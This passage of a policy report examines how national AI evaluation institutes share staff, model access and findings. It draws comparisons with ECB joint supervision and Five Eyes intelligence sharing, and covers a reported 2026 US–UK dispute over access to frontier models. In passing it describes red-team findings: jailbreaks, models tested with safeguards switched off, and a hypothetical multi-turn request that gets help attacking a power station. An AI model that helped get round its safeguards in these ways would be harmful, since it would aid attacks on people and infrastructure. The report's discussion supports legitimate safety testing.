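The two steering bodies can therefore set a common programme, but the staff still work for the four member bodies. This gives France quick access to people with very different skills. LNE, for instance, belongs to the system in which national laboratories compare their measurements, so its staff are used to stating uncertainties. But INESIA has to compete with the employers' other work for these people's time. For example, ANSSI would probably want its specialists back the same day if a large cyber-attack hit French hospitals.

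Japan shares oversight of its institute among ministries but keeps the staff in one organisation. About ten ministries and agencies, including those for defence, policing and digital affairs, take part in a liaison conference on the institute's work. The institute has its own director and publishes evaluation guides under its own name. An evaluator there has a clearer line of command than someone at Inria in France who works on INESIA projects. But the Japanese institute has to ask for help when it needs a skill that only one of the ministries has.

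### Joint teams in European bank supervision

Bank supervisors in the euro area have worked in joint teams since 4 November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 120 of the largest banking groups. National authorities had previously supervised these banks, each in its own way. The EU kept these authorities and created a joint supervisory team for each large bank, with staff from the ECB and from the authorities of the countries where the bank operates.

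An ECB official coordinates each team. The ECB changes coordinators every few years and usually picks someone from outside the bank's home country, which makes it harder for a government to protect a favourite bank. Under the ECB's 2014 framework regulation, members follow the coordinator's instructions in their work for the team. Each national group may also have a sub-coordinator, who can give colleagues from the same authority instructions that do not conflict with the coordinator's. National authorities choose and pay their own staff, although the ECB can require them to change an appointment.

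The team prepares decisions but does not make them. A Supervisory Board of ECB representatives and national supervisors agrees on a draft, which is adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within a fixed period. The bank then receives one decision, even if several national supervisors disagreed about it.

All the teams work from one manual and follow a planning cycle with roughly six steps:

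1. The Supervisory Board sets priorities for the next few years, based on risks that ECB and national staff have identified.
2. Planners work out a minimum amount of supervision for each bank, depending on its size and riskiness.
3. Each joint team drafts a yearly examination programme for its bank, with meetings, document reviews and requests for on-site inspections.
4. The ECB collects the requests, compares them with the inspectors available and puts a combined plan to the Supervisory Board.
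5. The teams carry out their programmes, while separate inspection teams visit the banks and report back.
6. Each team scores its bank's risks, which leads to decisions on matters such as how much capital the bank must hold. The results feed into the next year's priorities.

The AI bodies most clearly lack the fourth step. If the joint teams ask for 200 inspections and the authorities can staff only 150, someone has to choose which 50 to drop. AI institutes make similar choices whenever they test one model and skip another, but they usually decide separately, so two institutes could skip the same model without knowing that the other had.

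| Arrangement | Who sets the programme | Who directs staff | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS Taskforce | CAISSI in the chair; no public programme | Not public | CAISSI, in its published evaluations |
| Testing under the June 2026 order | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Not public | NSA director, on the threshold for covered models |
| Super Intelligence Force | The Force, for 120 days | Each agency, as far as is known | The Force, in a report to the president |
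| INESIA | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | The four member bodies | No general rule published |
| Japan's institute | The institute, with input from ministries | The institute | The institute |
| European joint supervisory team | ECB Supervisory Board | ECB coordinator, helped by national sub-coordinators | ECB |

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, examined the new system in a November 2016 report. It thought the ECB had set up a complex structure quickly and made a good start, but it found serious staffing problems.

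The ECB based its first staffing estimates on how many people national authorities had used for similar work before 2014, without analysing how many the new, more demanding system would need. Many national authorities then assigned fewer staff to the joint teams than the ECB had estimated. The auditors warned that this could keep the teams from supervising banks properly.

Divided control made the shortage hard to fix. A coordinator was responsible for the team's work, but national authorities decided whom to send, so the ECB had too little control over the size and skills of its teams. On-site inspections relied even more on national staff. ECB staff led only about 12% of them, and most inspectors came from the national authorities of the bank's home or host country.

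The auditors recommended that the ECB work out how many people each team needed and what skills they should have. They also wanted national authorities to make formal commitments, and the ECB to help judge whether the people those authorities sent were suitable and did the job well. The auditors could not fully assess how efficiently the system worked because the ECB refused to hand over some of the documents they asked for. Their findings on staffing are more reliable because they concern facts about who was sent and who led.

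The ECB later made more use of inspection teams with staff from several countries. In 2020, it reorganised its supervision departments, grouped banks with similar business models, and gave the joint teams more support from central specialists.

In 2023 the auditors published a report on credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. They found that the ECB had increased its efforts, but its yearly assessments took too long, and it did not consistently demand more capital from banks with higher risks. In 2024 the ECB announced a reform to speed up the assessments and let teams concentrate on each bank's main risks instead of covering everything every year.

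The 2023 findings are a warning to AI testers that a joint team can identify a risk correctly and still have little effect if the body above it responds slowly or weakly. The staffing problems are even more relevant, because the ECB had advantages that no group of AI institutes has. EU law requires national authorities to cooperate with it, and banks cannot refuse supervision. National bodies still sent too few people, so AI institutes should not rely on a general promise of "adequate resources".

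### A year's plan for three institutes

Suppose three institutes in different countries want to measure how well new models can attack computer networks. Institute A is large, B is medium-sized and C has six evaluators. They agree to build one shared test between January and June, run it on three models in the summer and autumn, and compare results by December. At least two institutes will test each model so that they can check each other's results.

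A offers the equivalent of four evaluators for a working year of 44 weeks, B offers two, and C offers one for half the year. The plan, in weeks of one person's work, might look like this:

| Work | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and check the shared test | 66 | 22 | 22 | 110 |
| Run it on three models | 45 | 45 | 0 | 90 |
| Compare results and write the report | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
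| Reserve for unexpected work | 45 | 11 | 0 | 56 |
| Total | 176 | 88 | 22 | 286 |

Institutes A, B and C form a joint team of five people to build the test, three from A and one each from B and C. The team has one lead, who can assign work to any member. The institutes then run the finished test separately, because a second evaluation is worth more if the people doing it have not been taking orders from the first tester.

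The three institutes need to share some decisions, but fewer than one might expect.

| Decision | Shared or national |
|---|---|
| What the common test measures, and when the team stops changing it | Shared |
| Settings and scoring for the common test | Shared |
| Which two institutes test each model | Shared |
| How large a gap counts as a disagreement | Shared, before anyone has results |
| When an institute may recall its staff | Shared |
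| Wording of the joint findings | Shared among those who sign |
| Whom to send | National, but the team's lead can ask for a replacement |
| Pay and promotion | National, with a written appraisal from the lead |
| Extra tests, including secret ones | National |
| Advice to ministers and action against a developer | National |

The lead can ask for a replacement because the lead has to answer for the work of people whom other bodies chose. This right is based on the ECB's experience.

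The plan should also cover what the institutes will do when their results differ. Suppose A reports that a model completed 55% of the attacks and B reports 35%, a larger gap than the institutes had agreed to accept. A sends B its logs, and B spends two weeks trying to reproduce the higher score. If B succeeds, the institutes publish the higher score and explain what B missed. If B fails, they publish both scores with the likely reasons for the difference, so neither institute has to sign a conclusion it does not believe.

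C has helped build the test but has not run it on any model. It could sign the description of the method and leave A and B to sign the scores. C's government would still learn how three models performed, and C would have contributed half a year of one person's time.

The reserve should be checked for each institute as well as in total. If a developer releases a fourth important model in September, two institutes will need 15 weeks each to test it, or 30 in all. The combined reserve is 56 weeks, but B has only 11 left. A could lend B someone for four weeks to work under B's lead. Otherwise, only one institute will test the fourth model, and the report should state this clearly.

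Losing staff early would do more damage. If A's government recalled all three of its builders after 11 weeks to deal with a cyber-attack, half of the building work would remain, or 55 weeks of one person's time. The two remaining builders would need more than 27 weeks to finish it instead of 11. The test would be ready in late October at the earliest, leaving little time to run it that year. The institutes could require a month's notice before a recall, or limit any one of them to two of the five builders. Ministers would accept a notice period more readily if it exempted real emergencies, but then it would not protect the team in a case like A's. Limiting A's share is safer, though B or C would then have to find another person.

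The plan also depends on developers, who may give one institute access and refuse another. If only A can test one of the three closed models, B could use the 15 weeks planned for that model to check A's methods on an open-weight model that both can run.

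## Secrecy and access to models

A joint plan works only if the institutes can get access to the models they agreed to test and are allowed to tell each other what they find. In 2026 neither condition was certain, even between the UK and the US, which have shared secret intelligence since the Second World War.

### Who can restrict what an institute knows

An institute holds five main kinds of information: its methods, its test questions, its access to models, its results, and the weaknesses it finds, such as jailbreaks. Company confidentiality, state classification, and export or nationality rules can each stop it from sharing this information.

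Company confidentiality comes from the agreement under which a developer gives access, and the developer can waive it. Governments classify information when they decide that disclosing it would harm national security, and a developer's consent does not lift that classification. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft of the American testing framework. If so, the three companies have read at least a draft of rules that the White House has not published.

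Export and nationality rules depend on who receives the information. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. These rules can therefore affect secondees as well as foreign institutes.

Developers' agreements with institutes are mostly unpublished, so the table shows where one would expect each restriction to apply, not confirmed terms.

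| Information | Company confidentiality | State classification | Export or nationality rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Seldom | If they show how to get dangerous help from a model | Seldom |
| Test questions | Seldom | If they contain weapons knowledge or intelligence | If they contain controlled technical data |
| Access to models | Always, for closed models | If the test runs on classified systems | If the government limits foreign use |
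| Results | Usually until release, sometimes longer | If they reveal a threat or a gap in defences | Seldom |
| Weaknesses found | Usually until the developer fixes them | If an enemy could exploit them | If they contain controlled technical data |

Several restrictions can apply at once. Suppose an institute finds a jailbreak that makes a closed model give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. The developer wants the jailbreak kept secret until it has a fix, and the government may classify the biological details. Even if both agree to tell a partner institute, export rules may prevent the partner from trying the jailbreak on the model.

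### A proposal for what to share

When the Network first met in 2024, its members committed to share research findings, test results, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate", which left them to decide what to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests how the British and American institutes could make those decisions.

Under the proposal, the institutes would consider whether information that would be useful to share includes a company's sensitive secrets, and whether a leak could threaten national security or help someone build more capable AI. If both answers are no, they would share it with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, they would keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, they would decide case by case.

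A dash in the table marks information for which Thurnherr explains only the risks.

| Information | Proposal | Benefit of sharing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute, and research plans | Share | Partners grow faster and duplicate less | Low |
| Standards for evaluations | Share | Better agreement on how to design and interpret tests | Low |
| Standards for managing risk | Share | Better agreement on how likely and serious a risk is | Low |
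| Testing software, such as Inspect | Share | Partners can contribute sooner | Low |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share | A future international reporting system becomes easier | Low |
| Unfinished research on safety and evaluation | Case by case | Less duplication | It may help make models more capable |
| Risk estimates and forecasts of capabilities | Case by case | Governments prepare for the same problems | They may show criminals which models are worth stealing |
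| Detailed test methods, including elicitation | Case by case | More institutes can run the tests | A leak could teach people to misuse models |
| Results of pre-release tests, once the model is out | Case by case | Agreement on what current models can do | Developers may object to the detail |
| Results of tests after release | Case by case | Agreement on what current models can do | Developers may object to the detail |
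| Results of pre-release tests, before the model is out | Withhold | — | Commercial or foreign rivals could benefit |
| Access to unreleased models | Withhold | — | Commercial or foreign rivals could benefit |
| Model weights, private data and training secrets | Withhold | — | Commercial or foreign rivals could benefit |
| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold | Partners could prepare for misuse of a stolen model | They may reveal how to break in |

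Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Thurnherr also gives general reasons for the UK and US to share information. If institutes expect similar things of developers, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the most lenient country. Openness would also make the two governments more credible, and better-equipped partners could take on some of the work. But preparing information to share takes staff time, and an institute that has told partners its strategy may find it harder to change. If everyone adopts the same research, they may also share its mistakes.

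The proposal is a sensible default, but its categories are broad. Test results, for example, include scores on both school maths and designing pathogens, though only the pathogen scores would concern a security service. Thurnherr acknowledges this and recommends splitting the categories further.

A harder problem is that partners need some of the riskier information to use the safer kind. For example, to check a finding that a model failed a hacking test, they would need to see the testers' elicitation methods and transcripts.

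Withholding early results also means most members may not learn of a dangerous capability until the public can use it. A short warning could reduce this problem. Without naming the developer or describing the test, the UK could tell partners that the next generation of models is much better at breaking into company networks. The developer would lose little, and the partners' cyber agencies would have a few more weeks to prepare.

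Thurnherr assumed that the UK and the US would both supply information, because they had frontier companies and better access than other members. Events in 2026 weakened that assumption for the UK.

### Agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026, the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, mainly for national security purposes (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Under the terms Edwards describes, government evaluators can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that the tests show what a model could do for someone who had got past its protections.

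OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the centre in 2024. A spokesperson said these were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST said the earlier partnerships had changed to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan. The terms of access can therefore change with a government's priorities, even when the companies and testers stay the same.

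The British institute also relies on developers' consent, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this. Even legislation might not be enough. Britain could bar an American company from selling an untested model in the UK, but it could not easily make the company hand over a model that the US government had forbidden it to export.

### Can one institute use another's access?

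No public agreement lets one institute use the access that a developer has granted to a partner institute. Public descriptions of the American agreements mention evaluators from across the US government but no foreign evaluators. When the British and American institutes tested the same models in 2024, the developer gave each institute its own access.

Events in April 2026 also suggest that one institute's access to a model does not extend to its partners. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected organisations. The British institute tested it and published its findings. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. When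 asked whether its AI Office had access, the European Commission did not answer. This evidence is indirect, because most of these agencies are not Network members and none is known to have asked the British institute for help.

A partner without access to a model can still test it by sending the test to an institute that has access. The partner packages the test as code, the institute runs it, and the partner gets back a score or a summary that the developer has approved. The partner never receives the model, but it has to reveal its test questions to the institute. It may also not be allowed to read the transcripts, in which case it cannot tell whether a better prompt would have raised the score.

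In March 2026, according to Edwards, the American centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these methods eventually worked on frontier models, a partner could run hidden test questions on a closed model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The partner would still need the developer's permission, and the government's if the model fell under export limits.

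### The access dispute of 2026

In June 2026, the US government imposed temporary export limits on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users. According to press reports, the reason was that officials had found a jailbreak. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report, adds that the ban covered foreign employees of American AI companies and that Anthropic withdrew the models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

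Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A White House official later told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* doubted this because the government had just blocked two models and lifted the block only after weeks of negotiation. A company that has been through that will probably feel pressure to comply with the next request.

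British officials were worried before they lost any further access. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the UK.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted American organisations on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time that Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models. The institute's letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, says that no organisation outside the US had the model, although headlines such as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) suggested that the company had singled out the institute.

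It remains unclear why Anthropic restricted the model. An unnamed British source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected a request from Washington, but nobody confirmed it. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) later stated as fact that a White House order had led to the restriction, but the other accounts do not establish this.

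OpenAI gave the institute early access to GPT-6 Astra that month. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested the model before its public release, so American policy had not blocked access to every new model.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. The report relied on two unnamed people, one a senior US official, according to CNA. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head reportedly helps manage the American testing centre.

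The US said it wanted to make sure its systems were secure before partners received them. The senior official added that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That policy could be consistent with the British test of Astra if the American review had finished first. A rule that American testers go first would only delay British testers, but a long enough delay would have the same effect as excluding them, because the developer may release the model in the meantime.

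The British government did not publicly confirm or deny the request. It said in a statement that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is also exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter.

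Narayan told Parliament the next day that the government had been working with the developers and the US to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* called the news a reversal of a White House ban. But "retain" implies that there had been no general loss of access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed such a loss.

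Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September reports concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement does not show that those two companies had resumed sharing. Asked how secure the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Later test results are better evidence of access to OpenAI's models. On 1 December, the institute published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra with their safeguards switched off. Both broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An outside tester would normally need OpenAI's help to switch off the safeguards. It is unclear whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, or whether it has ever tested Mythos 5.1.

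10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the institute's "capabilities and expertise" on 30 November. Britain can lend evaluators, share test software and explain its findings, but it cannot lend a closed model that it holds with a developer's permission. After September, it would also have reason to be careful with anything that might annoy the US government.

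### How the Five Eyes share secrets

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US share secret intelligence in a partnership called the Five Eyes. It began with a March 1946 agreement between British and American signals intelligence agencies, which intercept and decode communications. The governments kept the agreement secret for decades and published its text only in 2010.

The agreement made sharing the default. Each side would give the other its intercepts, decoded messages, translations and technical methods. A side could withhold something only if it asked to and the other agreed, and both intended to keep such exceptions to a minimum. Under most arrangements between AI institutes, by contrast, the institutes share nothing until someone decides that they should.

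The 1946 text also barred either side from working with a third country on communications intelligence without the other's prior agreement. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not sign, but the text did not treat the British dominions as third parties, and all three later became full partners.

The agencies now share staff as well as reports. They keep liaison offices in each other's countries, and some employees work inside a partner's teams. Australians and Americans jointly run a satellite ground station at Pine Gap in central Australia. On this report's scale, parts of the partnership have joint teams, which the AI institutes have barely tried between countries.

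Under originator control, the agency that produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it and how they may use it. If the US gives Britain a report on a foreign hacking group, Britain may not pass it to France without American permission, even if the French would find it useful. This control helps agencies share freely with their partners.

British courts tested the rule in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The government tried to stop a court from publishing seven paragraphs about his treatment, which were based on American intelligence, because it feared that the US would share less in future. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered their publication, largely because an American court had already made similar findings public. To protect the rule, the government then got Parliament to limit the courts' power to order the disclosure of sensitive intelligence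 to people in Mohamed's position.

### Why the same rule keeps others out

Originator control works well among a few partners who trust each other's security checks and have exchanged secrets for decades. For outsiders, each release needs permission, and a report that draws on several countries' intelligence needs permission from each of them. If three agencies each agreed to release material to Japan four times out of five, and decided independently, all three would agree only about half the time. An outsider may also be unable to ask for a report because it doesn't know the report exists.

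Membership does not guarantee equal treatment either. In 1985, New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship under its anti-nuclear policy, and the US then sharply reduced the intelligence it gave the country. Some cooperation survived, but an unrelated political dispute reduced intelligence sharing despite decades of common work.

The partnership is also less useful for access to models than for sharing findings about them, because frontier models belong to companies, while intelligence agencies own the reports they write. The UK could use a secure channel to tell Canada about a weakness in an American model, but it would still need the developer's consent if it had promised confidentiality. Britain's membership in the Five Eyes also did not prevent the reported September request. The June export limits applied to foreign nationals in general, with no reported exception for close allies.

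### The Network's other members

The UK and Canada agreed in their renewed partnership of October 2026 to improve information-sharing on AI security, including through what the Cabinet Office called "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They had already used the partnership's cyber branch in June to jointly urge organisations to act on the growing cyber risk from AI.

The Cabinet Office does not define "sensitive reporting". It could mean intelligence about criminals who use AI, reports of incidents, or the institutes' own test results. If it includes test results, the Network may divide into two groups: Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, which have access to Five Eyes channels as members, and the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which do not.

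The six could still receive sensitive findings by other routes. France and Japan have their own intelligence links with Washington and London, and the originator of a finding can choose to release it more widely. But the six would depend on that choice, and might receive a finding later or with less detail. The European AI Office would have a further difficulty. A regulator usually has to show a company the evidence against it, and the originator of a secret report may refuse to allow this.

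If the Network's ten members are too many to trust with dangerous findings, sharing those findings within a smaller inner group is better than not sharing them at all. But members outside that group would have less reason to share their own findings, which the inner group may need. In the Network's language tests, for example, Japanese and Korean raters judged answers that British and American evaluators could not have checked.

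Intelligence agencies often limit this problem by writing two versions of a report at the same time: a full one for people cleared to read it, and a shorter one for wider release that leaves out sources and methods. AI institutes could do the same. If the British institute found that a model could attack water companies' control systems, the full version might contain the prompts, the transcripts and the flaws the model exploited. The version for the whole Network could give the type of attack, the success rate with its uncertainty, how much effort went into elicitation, and what water companies should fix first. Japan could not repeat the test from the shorter version, but it could warn its utilities.

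Before a test begins, the institutes should agree on the contents of the shorter version and ask the developer to approve the format. Once a test has found something alarming, the developer, the security services and the trade negotiators will all have reasons to ask for delay.

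## Differences in legal role, resources and political direction

A developer may gladly tell the British institute about a flaw in its model but want to keep it from the European AI Office, which can fine the developer. Secrecy rules do not solve this problem, because it arises from the two bodies' different purposes. The Network's members also have very different amounts of staff and computing power, and their governments no longer want the same things from the Network.

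### A regulator among voluntary testers

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to let it evaluate a model. Most of the AI Office's partners, including the British institute, can only ask for access to models.

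Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in the US and Europe in eight weeks. Its engineers discover that a user can get the model to help break into a power station's control systems by spreading the request over a long conversation. They have a partial fix, so the developer tells the British institute about the weakness and asks it to try to defeat the fix. The institute and the AI Office have been planning a joint test of the same model.

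The developer worries that the institute will tell its partner, the AI Office, which might then open an investigation just before the launch. The Act punishes developers that break its rules intentionally or negligently, so a message showing that the developer knew about the weakness could become evidence against it. The developer's safest course is to tell the British institute nothing. It would then lose a free test of its fix, and the public would lose the chance that the institute finds a flaw in it.

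Promising to ignore a warning would also be a problem for the AI Office. A weakness is not necessarily a breach of the law, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the AI Office has to check that they do. The Act leaves the Commission some choice about when to investigate or fine, but officials who had made such a promise would struggle to explain it to the European Parliament after an attack on a power station. They would also be treating this developer better than a rival that had reported a similar flaw to them directly.

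The two bodies could agree on safeguards before such a case arises. The table shows how several would work here.

| Safeguard | In this case | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The British institute passes on only what the developer approves | The developer can keep the regulator uninformed indefinitely |
| Fixed delay | The developer has five weeks to fix the weakness before the institute tells the AI Office | Attackers may find it first |
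| Limit on use | The AI Office may act on the message to protect the public, but may not use it as evidence for a fine | Officials cannot forget what they have read, so the developer may not trust the promise |
| Separate staff | The AI Office's evaluators see the message, and the staff who prepare fines do not | Both groups may need the same few experts |
| Emergency exception | The institute warns the AI Office at once if serious harm is likely | The institute and the developer may disagree about what counts |

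A limit on use, a fixed delay and an emergency exception would together probably satisfy both sides. The AI Office would give up fairly little, because it could still use its own powers to demand the facts from the developer. The limit should therefore cover the developer's message but not the weakness itself. Otherwise a developer could protect itself from any fine by disclosing everything to London. With a five-week delay, the AI Office would still hear about the weakness three weeks before the release, in time to ask whether the fix works.

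American aviation has used a similar arrangement for fifty years. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, invited pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It soon concluded that pilots would be more open with a different organisation. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names before passing them on. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. Removing names protects pilots because there are many thousands of them, but it would do little for a frontier AI developer, because specialists could probably guess the model from a description of the flaw. An AI version would have to rely much more on limiting how the regulator can use the reports.

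Sending information in the other direction is also hard. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, but the British institute is not a regulator. The AI Office might therefore know about a dangerous weakness but need the developer's consent to discuss it with the evaluators best able to check it.

Sharing methods causes far less trouble, because no company risks a fine when two institutes discuss how to run a benchmark. The AI Office's safety unit contributed to a series of posts by Network members on good evaluation practice, according to Canada's post in the series, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* But the Canadian post calls good reporting a prerequisite for "meaningful oversight", and a developer could reasonably take this to mean that even an advisory institute expects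 regulators to read its reports.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

A legal right to test a model is of little use to a body that lacks the people and computers to do it. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues examined how the Network's members had divided the work in their three joint testing exercises.

The study distinguishes design authority, the power to decide on a test and its scoring, from infrastructure authority, control of the resources it requires. It divides design authority into "framework authority", which means setting the rules, such as what counts as harm, and "content authority", which means supplying tasks or languages within rules someone else has set.

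The researchers created one record for each member in each exercise. Ten members and three exercises would make 30 records, but the US did not take part in the third exercise, so there are 29. For each record, they used published reports to determine what the institute had designed, whether it had run any models, and whether it had worked with the models directly or with another institute's results. Three researchers coded every record separately and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

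| Members | Exercises led, wholly or in part | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises in which they led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | All three | All three | All three |
| Japan and the US | One each | One each | One each |
| Australia | None | Two | Two |
| France | None | One | Two |
| South Korea | None | One | One |
| European Union | None | One | None |
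| Kenya | None | None | One |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Singapore and the UK have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight members have a recorded role in two, for a total of 22 roles. The other seven records are blank because the report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it.

Institutes that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in all eight cases, while those with a smaller role did so in five of fourteen. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada is a rich country, so national income alone does not explain the difference. Canada translated material, rated answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, which is close to what Kenya did for Kiswahili.

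Kenya's role in design grew. In the second exercise, its staff rated answers and analysed the results in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other member to contribute new tasks without leading part of the exercise. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Kenya had gained authority over content but had no documented control over the framework or the infrastructure.

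Adan's group thinks this matters because the people best placed to notice a faulty scoring tool had little control over it. In the third exercise, automated judges disagreed with human raters on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge, and were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and apart from Singapore, which has Indian communities, Kenya was the only member from a region where people widely speak any of these languages.

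The second exercise complicates this argument because the judge was least reliable for Japanese, even though Japan had helped to lead the exercise. Automated scoring can therefore be unreliable for a language even when its speakers have considerable authority. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their records whether the division of power caused any of the scoring failures.

The researchers also coded twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa, two of which were Kenya's roles in the joint exercises. African teams that designed a project but did not control its infrastructure never had more than partial independence, for example because a company could withdraw the free computing credits they relied on. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They acknowledge this limitation and describe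 the result as a pattern in a few documented cases.

The researchers' largest problem is that public reports cannot show why an institute took a particular role. Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages because it had good translators and saw no need for another team running the same models. Reports may also describe the leading institutes' work more fully than other institutes' work, so an institute might have run a model without the report mentioning it. The researchers plan to interview participants, which would help with both problems.

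In the meantime, they propose conditions that a joint exercise should meet, and apply them to Kenya's part in the third one.

| Proposed condition | Kenya in the third exercise |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads on at least one type of harm or task, including its scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Each participant gets model access and computing power directly | Not met: the tests ran on the lead's platform |
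| Access lasts several years, on written terms | Not shown in the public record |
| Tasks reflect local risks, and testers check automated judges in every language | Partly met: the tasks covered regional risks, but the judges did badly in Kiswahili |
| Each participant may publish separately and keep using the data and tools it helped build | Partly met: Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors, but have no documented right to rerun the tests |

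There is also a good case for letting the best-equipped institutes lead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its July 2026 guidance that poor elicitation can make evaluators seriously misjudge a model. Results also have to be scored by the same graders to be comparable. If ten institutes each ran and scored their own share of an exercise, they could repeat the pilot's mismatched results on a larger scale. A small institute would also have to use scarce staff time to set up computers, when it might contribute more by writing tasks that nobody else could write.

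These arguments justify common settings and scoring, but they don't justify keeping smaller members from running the models themselves. Rerunning ten fraud tasks on an open-weight model takes little computing power, and Kenya's evaluators would learn more from doing so than from reading Singapore's results. Hardware may be less of a barrier than expected. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation in the study, designed and ran a speech recognition project with about 20 hours of high-end processor time.

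A sensible compromise would be for a well-equipped institute to run the main tests while every other member reruns a sample in its own language. Members could also lead where they know most. Kenya, for example, could decide what counts as a successful fraud against Kenyan users and how to score it. But the institute with the experts and access to the model should lead a test of a closed model's knowledge of biological weapons, even if it has led every previous exercise.

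### What governments now want from the Network

The US was the Network's first chair, according to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*. When members first met in November 2024, they prioritised foundation model testing, risk assessments for advanced AI systems and the risks of synthetic content such as fake images. Since then, the British institute, the American centre and the Network have dropped "safety" from their names.

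Their missions have changed along with their names. Britain shifted its institute's focus towards crime and national security. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the American centre in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. The third joint exercise appeared the following month without American participation. Nobody has published a reason for the absence. The timing suggests a connection to the new instructions, but the centre may have been busy reorganising. It stayed in the Network and hosted the December meeting.

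NIST said openly in February 2026 that the centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Any member may pursue its national interests, and the others presumably do. The American aim is easier to reconcile with tests of a model's hacking skill than with tests of its behaviour, because evaluators in Paris or Nairobi will not regard American values as a neutral basis for deciding what counts as harm.

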